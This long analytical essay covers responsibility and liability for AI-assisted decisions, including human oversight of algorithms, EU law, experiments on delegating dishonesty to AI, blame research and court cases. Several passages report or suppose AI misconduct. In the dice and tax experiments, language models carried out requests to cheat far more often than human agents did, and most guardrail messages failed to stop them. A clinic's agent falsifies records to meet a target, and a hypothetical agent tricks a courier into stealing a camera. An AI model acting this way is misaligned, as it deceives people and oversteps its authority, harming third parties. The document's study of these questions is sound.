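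Green doesn't want algorithms to decide without reviewers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, that this one is trustworthy, and that people can actually oversee it. The agency would have to test that oversight in experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who will use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a comparable rule for surveillance technology. City departments cannot use it until the council has seen a report and voted.

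One reply is that the evidence shows oversight failing under particular conditions, and those conditions can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines how the design of the system, the abilities of the overseer and the circumstances she works in affect whether oversight works. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that oversight is a job that organisations can design well or badly. The trial with traffic lights supports this reply. Green accepts that better methods may help but doubts that they can solve the problem, because agencies adopt algorithms that outperform people and then ask the same people to check them.

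That doubt is less convincing than it sounds, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can still be better at recognising some of its mistakes. Machines and people often make different ones. The scan reader may beat most radiologists across 10,000 scans, but any of them could still have seen the tumour it missed beside the pacemaker. As the calculation shows, the difficulty is using her judgement in those few cases without letting her wrongly overrule the system in many others.

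Reviewers also help in ways that counting errors doesn't measure. A patient can question a reviewer, and a welfare officer can notice that a claimant missed an appointment because her son was in hospital. These are good reasons to involve people in decisions, but they don't justify telling the public that reviewers will catch the system's errors when nobody has tested whether they do.

Institutional approval also has weaknesses. A city council that receives a 200-page technical report the night before a vote may rubber-stamp it, much as the radiologist does her scans. Green's claim that even perfect reviewers would lend respectability to unjust systems is a serious objection to police surveillance that would be wrong no matter how accurate it was, but it hardly applies to breast screening.

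Green and the defenders of oversight disagree less than they first appear to. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that organisations must set up oversight deliberately, may need to spread it across several people or levels, and should evaluate whether it reduces harm. This fits well with Green's default assumption that a reviewer gives no protection until someone shows otherwise. Applying that assumption would also have exposed the hospital's thirty-second schedule before any patient depended on it.

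### What EU law asks of a reviewer

The European Union's AI Act has two main rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit and medicine. Article 14, which is mostly about design, requires a developer to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 covers use and requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

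Neither article applies yet, because an amending law postponed the part of the Act that contains them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the new timetable, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). A hiring system like Herbert's would come under the 2027 date, and a scan reader that counts as a medical device would probably come under the 2028 date.

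The two articles cover competence and authority fairly directly, but they cover time much less. Neither sets a maximum number of cases per hour or a minimum share of errors a reviewer should catch, although a schedule of 28.8 seconds per scan could be evidence that the hospital wasn't supporting its reviewers. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since the physicians in Pakistan had been taught to evaluate AI critically and still followed wrong advice.

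### When a score is the decision

An older rule applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents, or another law authorises it. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest the result.

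If the word "solely" is read literally, an organisation could avoid the rule just by having somebody click "approve". Green makes this criticism, and European regulators anticipated it in their guidance, which says that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture".

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but refused to say how it weighted the factors, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

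The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would know how it had calculated the score but wouldn't have to give applicants an explanation under the rules on automated decisions, while the lender would have to give one but usually couldn't. The ruling doesn't ban credit scores, since the exceptions still apply, but it means a company can be the one deciding even when another company's employee gives the customer the answer.

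A court could apply the same reasoning to a hospital whose reviewers sign whatever the scan reader drafts, though a radiologist who looks at the scan has more information than a loan officer who sees only a number. The court would then have to judge how strongly the reviewers rely on the system, and their rate of agreement with it would be a poor measure. The reviewer with 1,000 cases a day overturned 39 recommendations and so agreed with the system 96.1 percent of the time. A perfect reviewer, who caught all 50 errors and introduced none, would have agreed 95 percent of the time.

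## Whom do people blame, and does using AI change their own conduct?

A radiologist who signs whatever an AI system drafts is usually short of time or too trusting, but other people may use AI to get a result they would be embarrassed to ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this.

### Cheating at dice

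In the basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. Each report earned them that number of cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

The first study had 597 American participants. One group reported the die rolls themselves, and 95 percent of them were honest. The others had a machine report for them. Some gave it explicit rules for which number to report for each roll, and about 75 percent of them were honest. Others chose its training data from three sets of examples, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes too high or always six. About half of them chose the honest set. The rest gave the machine a general goal by setting a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15 percent chose accuracy.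 In a second study, 596 people could choose whether to use the machine, and those who used it cheated at about the same rates as in the first study.

The figure for the dial needs some care, because any position except full accuracy counted as cheating. Someone who set it at random would have counted as honest one time in seven. But random choices would have put only a sixth of the cheaters at maximum profit, and between a third and a half of the actual cheaters chose that setting, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

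### Getting a lie without asking for one

Someone who cheats by writing rules has to enter a 6 next to a roll of 1, so she can hardly avoid noticing the lie. Someone who cheats by choosing training data only picks a set of examples and never has to state the lie. Each set showed ten rolls but only five of the reports, to imitate programmers who look at only part of their data. If anyone challenges her, she can say she wasn't sure what the machine would learn.

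Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group of people to predict what the machine would do after training on each set of examples, and the most common answers were right. So most people who picked the dishonest examples probably knew what they would get, and they could just as easily have picked the honest ones. They meet the knowledge and control conditions about as well as someone who wrote a dishonest rule. Their intent is harder to prove, but that doesn't make them less blameworthy.

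The same is true outside the laboratory. The developer that trained the appointment system on biased decisions was negligent because it didn't check for bias. But if a manager knew that the training records came from doctors who turned away women who spoke the language badly, and chose those records because these women's appointments took longer, she would be guilty of deliberate discrimination, even though she never told anyone to discriminate.

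In the dice task, lying is the only way to increase profit, so "maximize profit" is a request to cheat. Other general goals are more ambiguous. The clinic that told its agent to minimize late appointments may have wanted something honest, such as filling cancelled slots faster. Its instruction doesn't show that it wanted false records, unless the managers knew that the agent had no honest way left to meet the target.

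### Agents that refuse

In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask for significantly more of it from the model than from the human. The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people as agents and offered them a bonus for reporting what the writer wanted. These people carried out 42 percent of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 carried out 93 percent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The machines still complied more often than the humans when the two sets of instructions were swapped.

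A tax task gave similar results. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35 percent tax on it would go to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 26 percent of the fully dishonest requests and GPT-4 carried out 61 percent. Here people did ask machines to cheat slightly more, wanting them to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average, compared with 85.0 percent for human agents.

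Köbis and colleagues then tried to make four language models refuse to cheat by adding guardrails, which were short messages against cheating. One was a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, another said that misreporting in this task is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting. They put each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The prohibition at the end of the request worked best. With all other combinations of message and placement, three of the four models still usually cheated in the dice task. This is discouraging, because someone would have to write a separate prohibition for each kind of fraud, and a user who wants to cheat won't add one.

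The four models came out in 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. The findings about training data and goals don't have this problem, because the machines in those studies were very simple programs. But the stakes were tiny, and people who lie through a machine for 25 cents might not do so when a patient could get hurt.

A manager who wants a clerk to falsify records has to find one who will, and many would refuse. An obedient machine removes that obstacle. If the machine cannot deserve blame, the manager also has no accomplice to share the disgrace.

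### Drivers and their cars

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked Americans to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had two drivers, one to drive and one to watch and intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only the second driver made a mistake, by steering a car on a safe course into the pedestrian, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether it was a person or a machine.

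In other stories, both drivers made a mistake, because the first stayed on a deadly course and the second didn't intervene. Participants blamed the person more than the machine. In the first study, with 786 participants, the gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale that combined blame with causal responsibility. The second study, with 382 participants, included a car with no human driver. For the same mistake, the machine and its maker scored 75.6 when the machine drove alone and 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching.

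The gap was smaller in more realistic versions. It was about 11 points among 375 people who read a mock newspaper article, and only 2.6 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. So there is good evidence that people blame the human somewhat more, but the difference is not always large.

Meier, Wylie and Laham found in *Who's to Blame?* that people blamed whoever broke the rules, human or machine, in stories about driving, medicine and the military. The more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The researchers suggest that people hold machines to human standards when the machines seem to act on their own.

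The way a company presents its product could therefore affect who gets the blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment in which some participants read about an AI with a name, age, height and hobby. People who thought the AI had a more human-like mind tended to blame it more and the company less, although giving an AI these traits doesn't make its developer more careful. People can also hold a machine responsible without seeing it as a person. Neuroscience News' *Who’s to Blame?* reports that participants called an AI driving assistant a mere tool but still thought it partly responsible for what happened.

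### Excuses for oneself

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2024) found that people use AI as an excuse more readily for themselves than for others. In one of its three studies, 587 people imagined that either they or a stranger called Riley had ten dollars to share. About half read a story in which this person kept eight dollars and gave away two, after an AI adviser had called the split either ethical or unethical. Participants rated the behaviour from −50 to 50. When the AI had approved, they gave themselves −11.6 and Riley −20.8. When it had disapproved, they were harder on themselves, at −18.2, than on Riley, at −12.9. So the AI's approval helped mainly when people judged themselves, and its disapproval seems to have made them stricter with themselves.

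Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to have found the opposite. Across four studies, about 1,800 people imagined a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did this even when they imagined being that human. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest this is because an AI seems less free to choose. Unlike Dong and Bocian, they did not register their plans in advance, so their results deserve a little less confidence.

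The two sets of results are compatible. In the fourth bank study, participants with an AI teammate gave themselves 55.6 points but gave another person in the same position 64.1. With a human teammate, the figures were 45.3 and 55.1. Participants therefore favoured themselves by eight to ten points in both cases, and the AI was no more useful for shifting blame than a human teammate. Riley's judges had a better excuse than a teammate, because the adviser had told them that the selfish choice was fine.

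### What jurors think of a radiologist

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to 2 Minute Medicine (2025), 56.3 percent of jurors in the brain bleed case sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50.0 percent when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 percent when the AI had found it. The difference between the first two figures could easily be chance. In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, compared with between 63 and 66 percent in the other two groups.

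This evidence suggests that the reviewer who missed the tumour would not be protected much by the system having missed it too. She would do better if her lawyer told the jury how often the system's all-clear results are wrong. In the brain-bleed case, that information reduced the share of jurors who sided with the patient from half to about a third, probably because it showed them that such bleeds are hard to find.

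It can be fair to blame a radiologist more for overruling a correct warning, because the warning gave her an extra reason to look again. But if the system raises nine false alarms for every bleed it finds, she is usually right to overrule it. Jurors know the warning was correct, which she didn't know when she overruled it. A radiologist who fears their reaction may start calling back patients she believes are healthy. Following AI advice may be safer for doctors in other ways too. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Legal researchers concluded from it that doctors who accept AI advice, even for unusual treatments, probably face less legal risk than many people think.

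Penn State describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI flagged a brain scan but the radiologist missed the bleed. Nearly 75 percent thought she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent if she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. The jurors had a good reason for the distinction, because reading the scan twice is more careful. Radiologists cannot use this defence if their hospital gives them time for only one reading.

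### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the reactor, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. People usually use that term for the errors of operators, not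 those of designers or managers.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes, so they had little practice for such an emergency. American news reports still focused on the pilots' mistakes.

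People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the machine. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the error, and that investigators had worked for months before the public heard about it.

The experiments support a weaker version of this idea. People blame a machine less when a human is supposed to be watching it, but in Awad and colleagues' stories they mostly blamed the machine when it alone made the mistake. Participants also weren't told that the human barely had control. A better test would give the human driver one second to react in some stories and ten in others, and measure whether people blamed her less when she had only one. The brain-bleed jurors were judging the radiologist, so we can't tell from their verdicts whether they would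 rather have blamed a hospital that rushed her.

A survey can't establish that an operator gets too much blame, because that depends on how much she deserves, and most people can be wrong about that. But a survey can reveal inconsistency. Dong and Bocian's participants judged the same selfish choice differently depending on whether they or Riley made it, so at least one of those judgements must be wrong. They may have been too kind to themselves or too hard on Riley.

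Experiments on what people can know and do are more useful for deciding who is responsible. Köbis and colleagues' check on the training data showed that people could tell what the machine would learn, which undermines the excuse that they couldn't have known. For the reviewer, the equivalent test would be to give other radiologists the same scan and thirty seconds, and count how many find the tumour.

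## Whom does the law hold liable?

In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, agreed on a principle for laws about AI: "ultimate responsibility and accountability must always lie with natural or legal persons" (UNESCO, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

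The principle therefore doesn't require a human being to be liable. A court that orders a hospital company to compensate a patient has followed it, even if nobody who works there did anything wrong. The "AI actors" who can bear liability under the Recommendation include businesses and universities, although another paragraph uses the stricter-sounding phrase "ultimate human responsibility".

The Recommendation is voluntary, and it leaves each country to decide who is liable for what. Most legal systems offer an injured person several routes to compensation. The woman whose tumour the scan reader missed could win by one route and lose by another, because each requires her to prove something different.

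### Negligence

In English-speaking countries, negligence is the most general basis for liability. The claimant (the person who sues) has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and injured her through this carelessness. Civil courts usually require her to show only that each of these is more likely than not.

The duty of care is easy to establish here. A hospital and its radiologists owe it to their patients, and a developer owes it to people its product could foreseeably injure. The patient has a strong claim against the hospital if its managers set the thirty-second limit despite their radiologists' warnings, and against the developer if it never tested the system on women with dense breast tissue. If everyone was careful, she has no claim in negligence, however serious her injury is.

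She also has to prove that a careful reading would have found the tumour and that earlier treatment would have helped. The second is fairly easy to prove for breast cancer, because early treatment usually works. If her tumour had not yet spread on the day of the scan, the delay probably did her serious harm. Patients with deadlier cancers can fail to prove this. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's treatment and cut his chance of a cure from 42 to 25 percent. Britain's highest court refused to compensate him for the lost chance, because even prompt treatment would probably have failed. Courts in some American states do compensate patients for a lost chance.

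The radiologist who mislabelled two faint tumours is unlikely to be sued. Even if the patient could trace the system's mistake to those labels, the radiologist could argue that she had no reason to expect them to injure a stranger years later. She also has much less money than the developer.

### The radiologist and her employer

Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and courts compare the professional with competent colleagues rather than an ordinary careful person. The patient would normally need other radiologists to testify that the reviewer fell below their profession's standard. If most radiologists would have missed the tumour however long they looked, the claim fails.

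The case is harder if a competent radiologist would have found what the reviewer missed in five minutes but not in thirty seconds. The reviewer's lawyer would ask the experts what a competent radiologist can see in thirty seconds, while the patient's lawyer would ask whether a competent radiologist would sign a report after looking so briefly. The second question seems better, because the patient's doctor relied on the signature as proof that a radiologist had read the scan properly.

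*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability in clinical AI from professional accountability. For example, a medical board might discipline the reviewer for signing reports on scans she had no time to read, even if no patient could prove an injury, but disciplining her would not pay for anyone's treatment.

If the reviewer was negligent, the patient will probably sue the hospital. An employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, so the patient has to prove that the reviewer was negligent and that reading scans was part of her job. She doesn't have to find any fault in the managers. (If the reviewer is a contractor, the hospital may escape this kind of liability, depending on the country.)

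Under this rule, replacing a person with a machine can reduce a clinic's liability for the same mistake. If a staff radiologist at the clinic where the system reports on its own had carelessly overlooked the obvious tumour on the scan with the pacemaker, the clinic would have had to pay. But the software missed the tumour and no employee looked at the scan, so no employee was negligent in reading it. The patient instead has to show that the director was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the system. A legislature could correct this by making clinics liable for their software as they are for their staff. It would then have to decide which misses count as wrongs, since even a good system misses some tumours.

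### Defective software

A patient who cannot prove carelessness may still have a claim against the developer. Under product liability, she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product. Anyone who develops software counts as its manufacturer, including a hospital that trains a scan reader for its own use. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

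A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so, which may matter for a machine meant to prevent late diagnoses.

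A missed tumour doesn't always prove a defect. If the tumour was barely visible and the developer had published its error rates, a court could decide that nobody was entitled to expect better. The woman with the pacemaker has a much stronger claim, because patients can reasonably expect a scan reader to notice an obvious tumour whatever pacemaker they have. Careful testing is not a defence. The developer would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the system went on sale or while the developer still controlled it. A test with the new pacemaker would have revealed the problem, so this defence would probably fail. The patient could then receive compensation even if nobody was at fault.

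Some countries already deny manufacturers this defence, and the Directive lets them continue. Others may remove it for specific kinds of product if they can show that the public interest requires it.

The reviewer's signature doesn't reduce the developer's liability either. A manufacturer owes the injured person the full amount even if someone else's mistake contributed to the damage, and no contract with the hospital can change this. If another company supplied a defective component, such as the language model that drafts the reports, the patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then settle their shares. This is much like Kiener's view that each contributor is fully answerable, except that the patient can collect the money only once.

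The Directive also addresses part of Matthias's worry about machines that change after delivery. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. But a developer that still controls its software can't use this defence if the defect came from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. If a hospital substantially retrains the system outside the developer's control and puts the new version to use, the hospital can become liable as its manufacturer.

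These rules cover only death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to private property or data. They would not help an applicant whom a hiring program unfairly rejected. The women who lost early appointments because they spoke the language badly could claim compensation only if the delay harmed their health.

A patient normally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or twenty-five if the injury was slow to appear. The longer limit could matter for cancers that grow slowly.

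### How a patient can prove the defect

Few patients could find a fault in a trained model, so the Directive makes it easier for them to get evidence. The patient must first show that her claim is plausible, perhaps with the original scan and a radiologist's opinion that the tumour was obvious. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The judge can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. The judge can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over several million lines of computer records might not be enough.

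If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the system did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction injured her in ordinary use. The AI Act's rules on human oversight might count as such requirements once they apply. If the product is found defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

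Even with the developer's documents, the patient may be unable to explain why the system gave her scan a low score. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the system would have missed a tumour this faint even without a pacemaker on the scan.

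How much this helps will depend on the country. Where claimants already have to show only that something is more likely than not, "likely" may be little easier to prove. But German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so the change could be large there.

### When the European rules start

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private developer. Her court would apply existing national law, interpreting it to fit the Directive as far as it can. She might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

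The new rules also cover only products that go on the market or into use after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products, even if they injure someone years later. The hospital in the missed-tumour case bought its system before that date, so the patient would have to rely on the old rules, which do not mention software.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue the hospital. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. In a draft of the product rules, the Council of the European Union described it as a law on disclosing information and the burden of proof. In 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. So a patient can use the Product Liability Directive to get the developer's test results, but if she sues the hospital for setting a careless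 schedule, she depends on national rules of evidence.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has taken a much smaller step. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and is narrow. The firm presents it as a corollary of the slogan about computers and accountability attributed to IBM.

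AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable. A patient still has to prove every part of her claim, and the defendant keeps every other defence. The law specifically allows evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or entities. In the missed-tumour case, the developer could still argue that the cancer had already spread by the day of the scan, that no reasonable developer would have expected such an error, or that the hospital gave its radiologist too little time. It could also argue that the patient sued too late.

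Developers can still make much of Matthias's argument because they may argue about foreseeability. A developer may not claim that the machine did it by itself, but it may claim that it could not have foreseen what the machine would do, and it could use the same evidence for both claims. Courts will have to distinguish between them. The foreseeability argument is at least about what the developer knew and should have known, which is the right question in a negligence case.

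According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the law would lead judges to exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final wording should prevent that. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence that AB 316 prohibits, so the law mainly keeps future defendants from trying it.

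Whether a patient can use product liability at all is also less certain in the United States than in Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) reports that courts are unsure whether AI models are products. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI laws, has drafted a law for the states that would settle the question for the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. The draft would exclude narrow tools such as a scan reader, but it might cover the language model inside the clinic's waiting-list agent.

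The institute also objects to contracts in which the developer of a powerful model passes its liability to the businesses that use it. Its draft would void such contracts. The proposal is reasonable because a clinic that signs one may have to pay for a defect that only the developer could have found or repaired, and the developer then has less reason to look for it.

### A chatbot's promise

The Californian committee used a Canadian case to illustrate the defence that AB 316 prohibits. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he used the Air Canada website to book a flight to her funeral. A chatbot on the site told him he could pay the full price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare later. When he applied, the airline refused, because its policy required people to apply before they flew.

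Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, and won in February 2024. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers false statements. As the law firm Lerners explains, the tribunal had to find that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, the airline made it negligently, Moffatt relied on it, and he lost money as a result. He received $812.02 in all. The damages were $650.88, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

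Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) quotes the tribunal's response that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The BBC report that the Californian committee relied on attributes the words "separate legal entity" to the airline. Air Canada's actual argument was broader and no more convincing, because companies are often liable for what their human representatives tell customers.

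Air Canada said it would comply, but the decision does not bind other courts. In another message under the same title, the lawyer Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The result still seems right, but it is limited. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not that a company must pay for every false statement its chatbot makes. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have won.

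### Software that rejects job applicants

*Mobley v. Workday* raises the different question of whether a software supplier can be liable for decisions its customers make with its product. Derek Mobley applied for jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools. He sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that the tools discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability.

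The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. According to Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*, he then argued that Workday was an agent of the employers, which in law means someone who acts on their behalf. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. In July 2024 the court let this claim continue, finding it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants or sending them on to an interview.

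According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, the court reasoned that federal law prohibits discrimination by employers' agents as well as by employers. An employer therefore cannot avoid liability by outsourcing its hiring, and the agent can be liable too. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it held that SCHUFA made an automated decision by producing a credit score that a lender relied on heavily.

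At that stage the court asked only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. It has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. It also refused to dismiss claims under California law, partly because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

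On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and refuse permission for wider group claims, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. Workday points out that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that employers' own staff decide whom to reject. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

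If employers made every decision themselves, Workday should win on the agency claim. A recruiter who reads all 300 applications and glances at a score has made her own decision. One who reads only the twenty at the top of the list has left most of the rejecting to the software, even if she clicked the button that rejected the other 280. The court will need to know how employers used the scores, and that may differ from one employer to the next.

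### When the defendant lacks the records

An applicant also has to prove that the software scored her. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the case. It also argues that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This could mean that the software made no difference, or that an applicant who receives only a rejection email cannot tell whether software helped to reject her.

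Workday says that the data it handed over does not contain the applicants' ages, so the applicants' expert did not analyse age. Software can disadvantage older people without storing anyone's age, for instance by marking down applicants with long careers. But without ages, nobody can compare how often the software rejected older and younger people.

Organisations that use AI can lack evidence too. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot argues that EU law is getting better at deciding which organisation has a legal duty, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to explain a decision. Businesses often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model's version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that applied. A supplier may also replace the model, so a system that a company tested in the spring can behave differently by the autumn.

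In the missed-tumour case, the hospital has the scan and the signed report. By the time another hospital finds the tumour fourteen months later, the developer may have updated the system four times. If nobody saved the old version, an expert cannot run the patient's scan through it again or test whether a lower threshold would have caught the tumour. The hospital would also struggle to defend itself, because without the old version it might be unable to show that the developer's update caused the mistake.

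The disclosure rules in the Product Liability Directive only partly solve this problem, because a defendant can't produce records that nobody kept. A developer shouldn't benefit from keeping poor records, so courts should be readier to presume a defect when a careful developer would have kept the version that read the scan. The hospital can also protect itself in advance with a contract that requires the developer to record the version and threshold behind every report, and to keep old versions for as long as patients can sue.

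### A crime that no human intended

Prosecutors have to prove more than claimants in civil cases do, and to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty mind, which usually means that the person intended the harm or was reckless, that is, knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

In the missed-tumour case, nobody wanted the patient to suffer, and a reviewer who looked carefully during the thirty seconds she had was not reckless. A manager who knew that the schedule was making radiologists miss tumours, and hid the figures to protect a bonus, might well be reckless. Some countries also punish extreme carelessness that kills someone, which English law, for instance, treats as manslaughter. But most of the mistakes that might have caused this patient's injury are not crimes.

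The waiting-list agent is a harder case. A clerk who deliberately falsified a medical record might be committing a crime, but nobody at the clinic told the agent to falsify one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers agents that also hire people to do physical work. An agent with a credit card can already do this through ordinary freelance platforms. On RentAHuman, a website built for agents to hire people, one agent advertised for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man outside a club in Barcelona.

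Suppose a collector tells an AI agent to get him a particular old camera for at most €300. The agent finds one, but the owner refuses to sell. The agent hires a courier, tells him that the owner has agreed, and has him take the camera from her porch. Both the courier and the collector think she has sold it. If a human assistant had arranged this, the assistant would be a thief and the courier an "innocent agent", someone whom a criminal uses without his knowledge. But the law treats an AI system as software or property that cannot have a guilty mind, so perhaps nobody has committed theft.

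*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes three situations. In the first, an AI agent with a lawful goal commits a crime to reach it. This is the only situation in which it is clear that no human had a guilty mind. In the second, an anonymous user gives instructions and nobody knows what he intended. He may be guilty even if the police cannot find him or prove his intention. In the third, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and they hire people who don't know the plan. The user intended the crime, and using software and unwitting helpers should not excuse him.

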